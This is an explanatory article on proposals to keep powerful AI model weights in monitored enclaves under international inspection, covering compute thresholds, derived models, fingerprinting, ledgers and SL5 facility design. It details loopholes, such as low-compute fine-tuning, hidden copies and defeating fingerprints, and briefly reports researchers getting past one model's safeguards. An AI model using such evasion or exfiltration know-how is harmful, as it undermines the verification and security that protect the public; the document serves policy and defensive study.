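# Custody of AI Model Weights in Monitored Enclaves, with Access Logged for International Inspectors

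## What custody of model weights means and who proposes it

Custody of model weights is a proposed kind of arms control for artificial intelligence. Weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run or alter the model. Under a custody agreement, states would keep the weights of their most powerful models only in declared places. An international inspectorate would receive a record of every access, whether to adapt, copy or run a model. The nearest existing practice is nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency keep account of uranium and plutonium. No such inspectorate exists for AI. The literature is small, most of it from 2024 onwards, and custody usually appears in it as one option on a longer list.

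Inspectors would deal with two parties, the operator and the host state. The operator is the company or agency that runs the facility where the weights are stored. The host state is the state that has the facility on its territory or under its control. An agreement's covered weights are the weights it places under custody, including altered versions, because a few days of extra training can make a model more dangerous than the one inspectors first saw.

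### Weights, copies and uses

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. The program turns text into numbers, combines these with the weights through multiplication and addition, and produces the next fragment of text. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them until the model predicts its training data well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions.

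A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a portable drive from any electronics shop, and a network link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer it in 800 seconds, a little over thirteen minutes. The copy is exact and runs just as the original does, and copying leaves no mark on the original. The comparison with nuclear material fails here, because an inspector with a good scale can detect that a kilogram of plutonium has been stolen, whereas stolen weights are all still present after the theft. Custody therefore has to rely on monitoring the routes by which weights could leave.

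People do three things with weights. Training creates them. Fine-tuning adjusts existing weights to suit a task, usually with far less computation than the original training took. Inference means running the model, which only reads the weights. The usual unit for all this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training and fine-tuning take about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and inference takes about two. For the one-terabyte model that gives:

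| Activity | Example | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 trillion tokens of text | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Fine-tuning | 1 billion tokens of text | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Inference | one answer of 1,000 tokens | 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |

The figures assume that every weight is used to process every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time, which lowers all three figures but still leaves them far apart. In this example, fine-tuning takes a ten-thousandth of the compute used for training, and a single answer takes almost none.

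### What a training threshold misses

Training computation has become a common trigger for AI rules because it is expensive, fairly easy to define, and a rough guide to how capable a model will be. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from on-site inspectors, and smaller ones need no oversight. The ban on further training of an existing model starts at 10²³ FLOP.

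At 6 × 10¹² FLOP per token, a developer could fine-tune the example model on about 1.7 billion tokens before reaching the threshold for notifying inspectors. That is more than a billion words, or about twelve thousand long books' worth of targeting manuals, intercepted messages or chemistry papers.

Running the model is even harder to detect. The draft lets anyone keep up to sixteen H100s (a data-centre chip from Nvidia), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which is more than enough for the example model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses 20 per cent of a chip's rated speed as an illustrative figure for inference. At that rate, the sixteen chips would generate about 137 million tokens a day. They would draw about as much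 electricity as eighteen American homes, based on the paper's power figures for a 5,000-chip cluster, scaled down to sixteen chips.

The drafters chose the sixteen-chip limit to make an illegal training run hopelessly slow, which it sensibly does, but they never meant it to govern weights that somebody already has. A count of training FLOP also doesn't indicate a model's purpose, since the count is the same whether the model later drafts insurance letters or plans air strikes. The forum post *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* discusses verification between distrustful states. Its author expects that checking only aggregate properties, such as total training FLOP or the split between training and inference, will not be sufficient.

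Scher and colleagues' plan aims to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model. If a model already exists that could do catastrophic harm simply by running, they acknowledge, governance has to cover inference as well as training, and controls on inference "would require more invasive measures". Custody of the weights could be one such measure.

### The argument for confining weights

The fullest argument for custody comes from the earlier MIRI study by Scher and Thiergart, which surveys ways for one government to check another's compliance with an AI agreement. If the agreement restricts how states use a model, for example by banning weapons design or requiring certain safety measures for deployment, inspectors would need to know about every running copy and be sure that each one runs under the agreed oversight. Missing even one copy would defeat the purpose, because a state that wanted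 to break the rule would use that copy.

How could inspectors know of every copy? Scher and Thiergart consider several routes:

- Keep the weights inside the data centre that trained them, or inside a handful of such sites, and monitor those sites closely.
- Encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them.
- Run one small part of the model, perhaps a single layer, in a monitored centre and the rest anywhere, so that every use has to pass through the centre. They call this idea speculative, and it fails if a cheat can reproduce the missing part.
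- Bring nearly all the world's AI chips under controls that block or report inference on the model in question. They doubt that this could give strong guarantees, because some chips would escape, and they think it probably infeasible for any model that runs on consumer hardware.

They judge the first route the most promising. They also list strong security for weights among the measures that need an early start, and say it "may be the only chance to monitor inference". Weights have to be confined early because later security improvements cannot recover a copy that has already leaked.

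Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of confinement as medium and estimate that it would take one to five years, or until late 2029 at the latest, counting from the study's publication in November 2024. This is a rough judgement based on reading and talks with experts, not on any trial. It is also in tension with their warning elsewhere in the study that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years. For that warning, they cite work by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, who call their strictest standard SL5.

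Scher and Thiergart attach the condition that security must hold even against the country that operates the data centre, which explains much of the difficulty. Ordinarily, the owner hires the guards, holds the master keys, vets the staff and keeps strangers out. Under custody, inspectors also have to worry about the owner, because the host state can give the guards orders, can put pressure on the engineers and may have built the facility. Scher and Thiergart suggest international collaboration on security to meet this condition, and expect that someone would have to monitor the security continuously. MIRI's *Summary* of the study, a plain-language version from March 2026, is similarly cautious. It describes watching every copy of a deployed model as difficult, but says this "may nevertheless be doable" if a small number of data centres can secure the weights from theft.

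Even perfect confinement of the weights would meet only half of the requirement. Inspectors would know where inference happens, but not what the model was doing there. Finding that out requires logs and a way to check them, and Scher and Thiergart expect this to be hard too when the inspected party is trying to deceive.

### Where the weights would sit

Proposals differ over what physically holds the weights in place.

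The simplest version keeps the weights in a national facility under inspection. The host state stores its models on its own soil and uses them there, sending in questions and receiving answers, while inspectors make sure the weights stay in the facility. This version is politically attractive because states would give up less than under any other. Its weakness is that everything depends on whether inspectors can trust a facility that belongs to the party they are inspecting.

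Another version locks the weights to approved chips. Encrypted copies could then be moved elsewhere, since they would be useless on any other hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes one form, in which a secure processor sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and enforces rules on what the chip may do. According to the paper, these rules could include a ban on moving the weights of powerful models to unapproved devices. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study led from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) sketch several parts that such a system might use: a registry that holds a fingerprint of each model, licences that unlock a chip only for a named model, and a ledger on each chip of every model loaded into its memory. They present much of this as speculative and say nobody yet knows whether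 the ledger can be made robust. Scher and Thiergart likewise worry that the chips that decrypt the weights may not be secure enough.

The third possibility is to divide the weights among states. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a possible joint project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, and at least six of the nine would have to agree before the weights could be decrypted. Leaders of all the founding states would also hold kill switches for the data centres.

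The author proposes these measures to guard against the strongest partner, the United States, which would have 52 per cent of the votes and half of the data centres and might seize those data centres once the project succeeds. Splitting the weights partly addresses this risk. A model has to be in usable form while it runs, so divided weights protect a stored model better than one already running on American soil, and the kill switches have to cover running models. The author adds the words "if technically feasible" and describes the whole note as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications.

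### Watching the chips instead

Most work on verifying AI agreements starts from hardware. Inspectors would find out where the AI chips are, track new ones from the factory, and check what large collections of them are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, gives the most detailed plan. It would check both that a state's declared uses of chips are accurate and that the state has no undeclared chips. Both checks would draw on six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the network cables between them, sensors that measure things like power draw, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If one source fails, the others may still catch the violation. By the paper's own account, the technical layers need a good deal of research before they could withstand a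 determined state's efforts to evade them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with relatively little preparation.

Monitoring chips has several advantages over custody of weights. Harack and colleagues point out that chips are physical objects, so they are easier to place under verifiable controls than data or algorithms. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than twenty plants that make advanced chips, and they also recommend tracking chips from production. Errors do less damage too. If inspectors lose track of two per cent of the world's chips, a cheat gains at most two per cent of the world's computing power, whereas losing one terabyte of weights can permanently end custody of a model. Chip monitoring can also reveal an undeclared model, which custody cannot do because inspectors guarding an enclave learn nothing about weights that were never placed in it.

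Proposals to monitor chips cover deployment as well as training. Baker and colleagues include rules on deployment, and one of the example claims in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* is that a given set of chips does inference and no training. But Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips over several months, to avoid intruding on smaller work. That includes a service with millions of users, but a military unit running the example model on sixteen chips is far below the threshold. Scher and Thiergart note that outsiders may find it difficult to detect the use of AI for cyber operations and for AI development itself. The same work also needs fewer chips over time. On the trend they cite, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold a year, so a job for 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about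 1,000 two years later.

A more recent proposal would use human inspectors instead of vaults and sensors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) calls for American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to work logs, code and internal messages, and for an audit of chip makers' production and sales. Such inspectors could see fine-tuning that no FLOP threshold would catch, and the proposal needs no new technology. The article argues that inspectors would give away little, because states can steal AI companies' secrets anyway and preventing such theft would remain enormously difficult. If that is right, confining weights is a long way off. Inspecting companies would also miss weights held elsewhere, such as on a ministry's own servers.

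Custody and chip monitoring complement each other. Custody guards only the models that states choose to declare unless somebody also rules out secret training. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* states that locked weights become the basis of a powerful system of governance when other methods confirm that no large training runs are taking place outside it. Chip monitoring, in turn, has no good way to deal with a finished model on a small machine.

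### Custody by treaty and protection against theft

Treaty custody has less support than the number of papers on weight security might suggest. Scher and Thiergart propose confining weights so that one state can verify another's conduct, but they present this as a building block in a survey, not as treaty text. The paper on hardware-enabled guarantees proposes locked weights as part of an international framework. Forethought proposes shared control by treaty, but among partners in a common project, which China would be invited to join but would not help found. Harack and colleagues supply useful components, but they argue more broadly for verifying rules on computation in general. The later MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues builds its training limits around chips and FLOP. It also requires states to give the treaty's technical body copies of a monitored model on request, which adds to the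 places where weights can leak.

Other authors want only to protect weights from theft. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April 2026 that model weights are among the things China may want to steal. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that US defence and intelligence bodies, with others, agree on security guidelines for weights and test them in a government facility. It separately recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

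Custody would require much of the same engineering as ordinary security, and Scher and Thiergart expect that developers may confine their weights anyway for security reasons. But custody is also meant to restrict what the developer itself can do with the weights. A company could meet a very strict standard against theft and still give a copy of its best model to its own defence ministry, because a transfer the company chooses to make would not count as theft under that standard.

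## Deciding which weights are covered and declaring every copy

A treaty can forbid a company to hand its best model to a defence ministry only if it defines which models it covers. The parties need a rule for when weights come under custody, a rule for altered versions, and a list of every copy. Errors at this stage are hard to correct, because inspectors will check all later activity against the initial list.

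### Choosing a trigger

More drafting has been done on training computation than on any other trigger. The draft treaty of November 2025 by Scher and colleagues sets three thresholds: an advance report and monitoring at 10²² FLOP, a ban on post-training (further training of an existing model) at 10²³ FLOP, and a ban on all training at 10²⁴ FLOP.

The agreement's counting rules are meant to close some loopholes. Chips can compute with shorter, less precise numbers, so a developer must count either the operations it performs or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. A "training run" includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and anything else that adjusts the weights. Any training of a model older than the agreement counts as post-training and so falls under the ban with the lower threshold. This clause covers many models, since 50 to 100 had already passed 10²⁴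 FLOP by mid-2025.

A developer can calculate the FLOP figure before a run starts, from the size of the model and the amount of data. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. That reason for using FLOP is weaker under custody, where many of the weights already exist and inspectors could test them. A FLOP threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If they go on improving threefold a year, a developer could match a 10²⁴ model three years later with about 4 × 10²² FLOP. The draft lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, the United States and China, the first members of its Executive Council, each have a veto.

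A more serious weakness is that all three lines measure the size of a run and take no account of how capable the model was beforehand. Suppose an operator fine-tunes the example model on 100 million tokens, roughly seven hundred long books. At six FLOP per weight for each token, the cost is:

6 × 10¹² × 10⁸ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is 6 per cent of the monitoring threshold and 0.6 per cent of the level at which the post-training ban starts. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, so at the same speed they would finish this job in about ten and a half hours. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because a student who trains a harmless one-billion-weight model from scratch on 100 billion tokens uses exactly the same amount of computation. Training computation is a sensible way to decide which models enter custody, but after that any change to a model's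 weights has to be reported, however little computation it took.

Measured capability is closer to what governments worry about, but the result depends on the test. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did very well on the usual benchmarks, where the newsletter Import AI (2026) put it level with or behind the American models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes, found it far behind the newest models at cyber work. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it scored 32.2 per cent on a test of writing software exploits, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. A trigger based on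 general benchmarks might well cover Kimi K3 when one based on exploit-writing would not. Operators would also have a motive to make their models score badly, and a few hours of fine-tuning could make a passing result obsolete.

The parties could also name the models. Scher and colleagues note that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the ships to be scrapped by name. The US Commerce Department also named specific models on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models to foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the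 Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The department withdrew the order eighteen days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

A list of names is quick to write and clear on the day of signing. But a company can fine-tune a listed model for an afternoon and sell the result under a new version number, which is harder to recognize than a renamed battleship. A workable agreement would probably combine the triggers. States would have to declare any model above a FLOP threshold, the list would name those models, and capability tests would let inspectors add a small but dangerous model or remove an obsolete one.

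### Altered versions

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), a paper on tracing where models come from, defines a model as derived from another if its developer made it by processing the other's weights, for instance through further training or compression. A model trained independently from scratch is not derived. An agreement could adopt this definition and start from the rule that derived models have the same status as their parents, though the rule will be difficult to apply in some cases.

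Developers save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished weights, so that they can resume training after a crash instead of starting over. Saving one every six hours for ninety days produces 360 files, each a terabyte or more. The early ones are nearly worthless, but the last few are almost as good as the finished model. Some are arguably more dangerous than the finished model, because developers usually wait until near the end of training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Covering every checkpoint is the safe choice, and an operator who finds the list too long can destroy the early files in front of inspectors.

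A compressed copy of a covered model must stay covered, or operators could escape the rules by compressing their models. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, and pruning removes some weights. At four bits per weight, the example model shrinks to 500 gigabytes and fits in the memory of seven H100s. Heavy compression damages a model, so inspectors might eventually release a badly degraded version from custody, but the operator should have to show the damage first.

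Small add-on files are harder to classify. The best-known kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a correction to them. Model weights are stored in large grids of numbers, and a grid of 16,384 by 16,384 holds about 268 million. LoRA trains two thin grids, one of 16,384 by 16 and one of 16 by 16,384, and multiplies them to get a correction the size of the full grid. Together the thin grids hold about 524,000 numbers, roughly a five-hundredth of the original. At that ratio, an add-on for the example model takes up about 4 gigabytes at two bytes per number and fits on a cheap memory stick.

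An add-on may be what turns a general assistant into one that plans air strikes, so it seems reasonable to require an entry for each add-on, tied to its parent model. It also seems reasonable to ask for less physical protection than for the full weights. An add-on does nothing without its parent, and a busy operator may produce thousands, which is a fair argument for keeping them out of the vault. If the operator permanently merges an add-on into its parent, the result is a new terabyte of covered weights.

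Merged models combine the weights of two or more parents, in the simplest case by averaging them. Under a strict rule, a merged model is covered if any of its parents is. A developer who blends 1 per cent of a covered model into a public one has to put the whole mixture under custody, which is inconvenient but does no harm to security. Setting a minimum share of covered weights for coverage would be easier on developers, but they would soon produce models just below the minimum.

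Distillation is harder to handle through custody than any of these, because no weights move. A developer trains one model on another's outputs, which transfers some of the other model's abilities. Suppose an operator has the example model write 10 billion tokens of worked answers and uses them to fine-tune a public model with 100 billion weights. The fine-tuning takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, again below every threshold in the draft treaty. The case for covering the fine-tuned model is that some of the example model's abilities are now outside the enclave.

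But model-written text is all over the internet, so nearly every new model would count as distilled to some degree, and inspectors could not check compliance with a strict rule. Baker and colleagues consider their verification plan to cover a rule on 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule on all of it, since a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computing. States would also quarrel over individual cases. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some American officials have already suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. It would be more practical to treat a distilled model as a new one, subject to the ordinary triggers, and to require the covered model's operator to record large exports of its output.

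### Recognising a file and its descendants

Inspectors can check that a file on a drive is the declared one by using a hash, a short string that a standard program calculates from the whole file. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop changes the beginning to ef537f25. Such methods are designed to make it practically impossible to find two files with the same hash, so if today's hash matches last month's, nobody has changed the file. The operator can share the hash without revealing the weights. If the operator hashes each gigabyte separately, inspectors can also check a random sample of the pieces instead of reading the whole terabyte.

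A hash can't identify altered copies of a declared model, because any change to the file produces a completely different hash. If an operator raises one weight in a trillion by the smallest possible step, the model's answers hardly change, but the hash no longer matches. The hash also changes if the operator saves the model in a different file format or renumbers its internal units, which reorders the weights without affecting the calculation. A mismatch therefore shows only that this exact file is not on the list. A match doesn't show that the file is a working model, because the operator could have declared a terabyte of random numbers, so someone has to load the file and test it.

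Research on stolen and relabelled models offers better tools for recognising descendants. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes watermarks, which a developer adds to a model in advance, from fingerprints, which rely on features the model already has. Fingerprints suit custody better because most existing models have no suitable watermark, and a state is unlikely to let foreigners alter its models to add one.

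Inside a facility, inspectors could in principle compare the weights directly. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a score that requires both sets of weights but no test data. In experiments on simple networks and on GPT-2, a small, old language model, the score distinguished independently trained models from fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants and from models with LoRA add-ons merged in. It grouped distilled models with the independently trained ones, which fits a rule based on whether weights were derived from the original rather than on whether the models resemble each other. The paper cautions that a score alone does not prove where a model came from, and also recommends release records and human review.

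Heavy fine-tuning can weaken such evidence. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), match scores for two fingerprints based on a model's parameters dropped clearly for some fine-tuned models, while the paper's own method gave a near-perfect match for all of them.

Other fingerprints are based on how a model responds. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, put 250 fixed questions to 32 open models and recorded which words each model favoured shortly before it answered. Their score is the number of words that appear on both models' lists, divided by the number of distinct words across the two lists. An 8-bit copy scored 0.92 against its original and a 4-bit copy between 0.82 and 0.85, but two different models in the comparison pool scored as high as 0.81. Models trained separately on identical data averaged 0.48, above the 0.39 for fine-tuned models that shared a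 parent. An inspector relying on this score could easily accuse the wrong laboratory.

If a state refuses access to a suspect model's weights, inspectors may still be able to send the model questions. *Stemma* (2026) tests for a family relationship using only a model's answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on models memorising recent training examples more strongly than earlier ones. The order of the training data therefore leaves a trace in the finished model and its descendants, which someone who knows the order can look for. Under custody, the operator could deposit a hash of its training order with the inspectorate at the start and reveal the order itself only in a dispute.

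These methods give inspectors good reason to ask further questions, but hardly enough evidence for a formal finding that a state has broken a treaty. Inspectors can use them only on models they have found. The largest model in Wu and colleagues' test had 32 billion weights, about a thirtieth as many as the example model. Most of the alterations in these experiments are ones developers make for ordinary reasons, whereas a state with something to hide would choose alterations that defeat the test.

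### A ledger for the example model

For the form of the declaration, Scher and colleagues' rules for chips are a useful precedent. Each state would submit a register of its large chip clusters within 120 days, with locations, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. A ledger of weights for the example model might look like this, with invented drive numbers and hashes:

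| Entry | File | Made from | Size | Drive | Hash begins | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-01 | Finished weights | Original training | 1 TB | 0417 | 7be2 | In use |
| A-02 | Backup | A-01 | 1 TB | 0932 | 7be2 | Under seal |
| A-03 | Late checkpoint | Original training | 1 TB | 0933 | c05d | Under seal |
| A-04 | 4-bit version | A-01 | 500 GB | 0418 | 19fa | In use |
| A-05 | LoRA add-on | A-01 | 4 GB | 0421 | e83b | In use |
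| A-06 | A-01 with A-05 added in | A-01 and A-05 | 1 TB | 0422 | 402c | In use |
| A-07 | Old backup | A-01 | 1 TB | 0288 | 7be2 | Drive broken |

Entries A-01, A-02 and A-07 have the same hash because they are identical copies, so the ledger needs drive numbers to tell them apart. The "made from" column lets inspectors trace A-06 back to its parents without fingerprinting, provided the operator has filled it in honestly. A-07 stays on the list although its drive no longer works, because a repair shop might still recover the data. Scher and colleagues likewise count broken chips as working until somebody certifies their destruction.

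An operator can copy the weights in thirteen minutes, so updating the declaration every 90 days would be far too slow. The operator should declare each new stored copy before making it. Copies in the working memory of chips are created and deleted hourly, so they belong in the access logs instead.

Even an honest operator may have trouble filling in the table. Backup systems make copies automatically, cloud storage may keep duplicates in several buildings, and engineers leave old versions on test machines. Partner companies that run the model for customers have copies too. If the agreement punishes every omission, an operator that later finds a forgotten backup has good reason to keep quiet about it. Inspectors would probably get a more accurate list if the agreement included a grace period in which operators could report such discoveries without penalty.

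### Copies made before the declaration

A ledger can list every declared copy correctly and still be incomplete. Someone may have copied the weights a week or a year before the declaration, and the remaining files would look no different. Nuclear inspectors are better able to detect omissions. In 1992, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors took samples at North Korea's Yongbyon site, and chemical analysis suggested more plutonium work than the government had declared.

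Inspectors can still look for indirect evidence, such as old network and storage logs, purchase records for drives and contracts with backup firms. They can also interview the engineers who trained the model. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are widely applicable, and a whistleblower may be the best hope here. These methods should reveal a fair number of careless omissions. They are much less likely to reveal a one-terabyte drive that a state deliberately set aside, even though one such drive would make its claim to have listed every copy false.

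For future models, the parties can largely avoid the problem by entering each training run in the ledger before it begins and conducting it at a site already under inspection. If the weights then stay at a few monitored sites, as Scher and Thiergart propose, they are never left unwatched.

A copy missing from the opening inventory matters more when the limits on new models are stricter. If progress continues and much better models are available to everyone by 2028, a secret copy from 2026 loses most of its value. But Scher and colleagues want a treaty that halts progress, possibly for decades. A copy hidden in the first month might then remain one of the most capable models in the world for as long as the treaty lasted.

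### Weights that are already public

Nobody can list every copy of a model once its developer has published it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion, so anyone with enough storage can download a model larger than the example. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that publication permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor use or withdraw the model. Rule-makers have mostly accepted this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes an American export rule of January 2025 that covered certain closed weights and excluded published ones. Scher and colleagues concede that people will keep using published models, and aim only to prevent large modifications to them.

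An inspectorate should still keep reference copies of the main public models. A state caught with an undeclared model is likely to say that it adapted a public one, and inspectors will need those copies to test the claim.

How much custody can achieve depends heavily on how far open models trail closed ones. In July 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to attack. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the networks. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it used fewer tests, and warns against drawing conclusions about anything other than cyber.

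Later estimates fall in a similar range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, gives a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The gap in general ability looks shorter, at about four months according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the newest figure. It found that on 3 December the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, while the best American open model was 177 days behind.

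If a model enters custody on the day it goes on sale, anyone may be able to download a comparable model within three to seven months. A ministry barred from using the covered model for weapons work could then use the public one, and the enclave's inspectors would have nothing to report.

Even a few months before an open model catches up can be useful. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected users in April 2026, and those users found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before an open model of similar ability appeared. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) identify GLM-5.3, which appeared five months later, as such a model. They report getting past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, but CAISI also judged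 GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model.

The published figures may also understate the lead that custody protects. They count from a closed model's public release, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Custody from the first day of training would cover that earlier period. It would also cover versions that a ministry had fine-tuned on secret data, which may never have a public equivalent.

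A state could end custody of a model by posting its weights online, so an agreement would have to treat publication of covered weights as a breach. Governments show little sign of moving that way. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to commit tens of billions of dollars to American open models, because most of the capable ones are now Chinese.

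## Building a facility that weights cannot leave

Custody of unpublished weights depends on the building that holds them. An ordinary data centre is a poor choice because it is built to move large amounts of data in and out quickly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft that appeared in March, has the most detailed design for a safer facility. That design is meant to protect AI companies from foreign spies, so an inspectorate would have to adapt it to give foreign inspectors access.

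### Five levels of security

The name SL5, short for Security Level 5, comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It lists 38 ways of stealing weights, most of which attackers have already used against real systems, and defines five levels of security by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defence |
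|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that getting there would probably take help from national security agencies. Some of the experts it interviewed thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a top priority, in which case no building can guarantee custody.

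Thiergart and her co-authors take a middle position. They plan for an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion and can use infrastructure their state has built over decades. They aim to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, so that an AI company could switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only the parts that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff. According to MATS, an AI safety research programme, the team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with leading AI companies.

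The target is consistent with Scher and Thiergart's estimate that confinement would be feasible by late 2029 at the latest. But Thiergart worked on both documents, so the agreement between them is weak evidence that either date is realistic.

### Inside the facility

The design places one isolated area inside another. The outer area, called the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can include several sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. Every link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

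The Weight Enclaves are inside this network and contain the models and every machine that reads the weights directly, whether for training, fine-tuning, inference or research into how a model works. Each enclave occupies a single building, and no network joins one enclave to another. Hardware at the boundary limits how much data can leave per second, and anyone who needs to send more has to carry it on encrypted drives. This rule would help inspectors, because any legitimate move of the example model to another site would involve a person with a drive, and inspectors can count and seal drives far more easily than they can follow network traffic.

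Machines in an enclave run only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Engineers may not write and run code interactively there, which many researchers would find painful. Experiments that need unreviewed code take place in the outer network. Signing each program separately does not fully prevent leaks, because a hostile computer could combine several approved operations to leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want companies to check permitted sequences of operations as well. The AI chips also need their own protections, which current products only partly provide.

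The building follows American rules for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, there are no windows unless safety codes require them, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Staff enter through two interlocking doors with sensors that detect a second person slipping through. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a sensitive receiver can pick up, so racks that process covered models need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

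The single-building rule would cause trouble for a normal AI company that spreads training over several sites. The sites must exchange updates constantly, and the rule would force them to carry those updates on physical drives. The paper mentions one exchange a day as a speculative possibility for reinforcement learning, and raises the question of whether long-distance links could ever be safe enough to replace the drives. An agreement that banned large training runs would make this problem much less pressing.

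The SL5 Network's other feature, which matters more for custody, is that it has no link to outside customers. Its designers mainly have in mind a company whose models do AI research internally. RAND called for more research on how to serve outside users at SL5. A custody facility that let a ministry or the public query its models would need an extra outward link, and the facility's security would depend heavily on how much data that link could carry.

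### Limiting what leaves by cable

Capping outbound bandwidth works because model weights are much larger than the answers a model sends out. A one-terabyte weight file is 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it out takes 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second data-centre link, but about 93 days (8 million seconds) at 1 megabit per second, which is slower than most home broadband.

Suppose the facility generates 10,000 tokens a second, enough for about 860,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each day. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 131,072, or 2¹⁷, it takes 17 bits to specify which one it chose. The answers then need:

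10,000 × 17 = 170,000 bits per second

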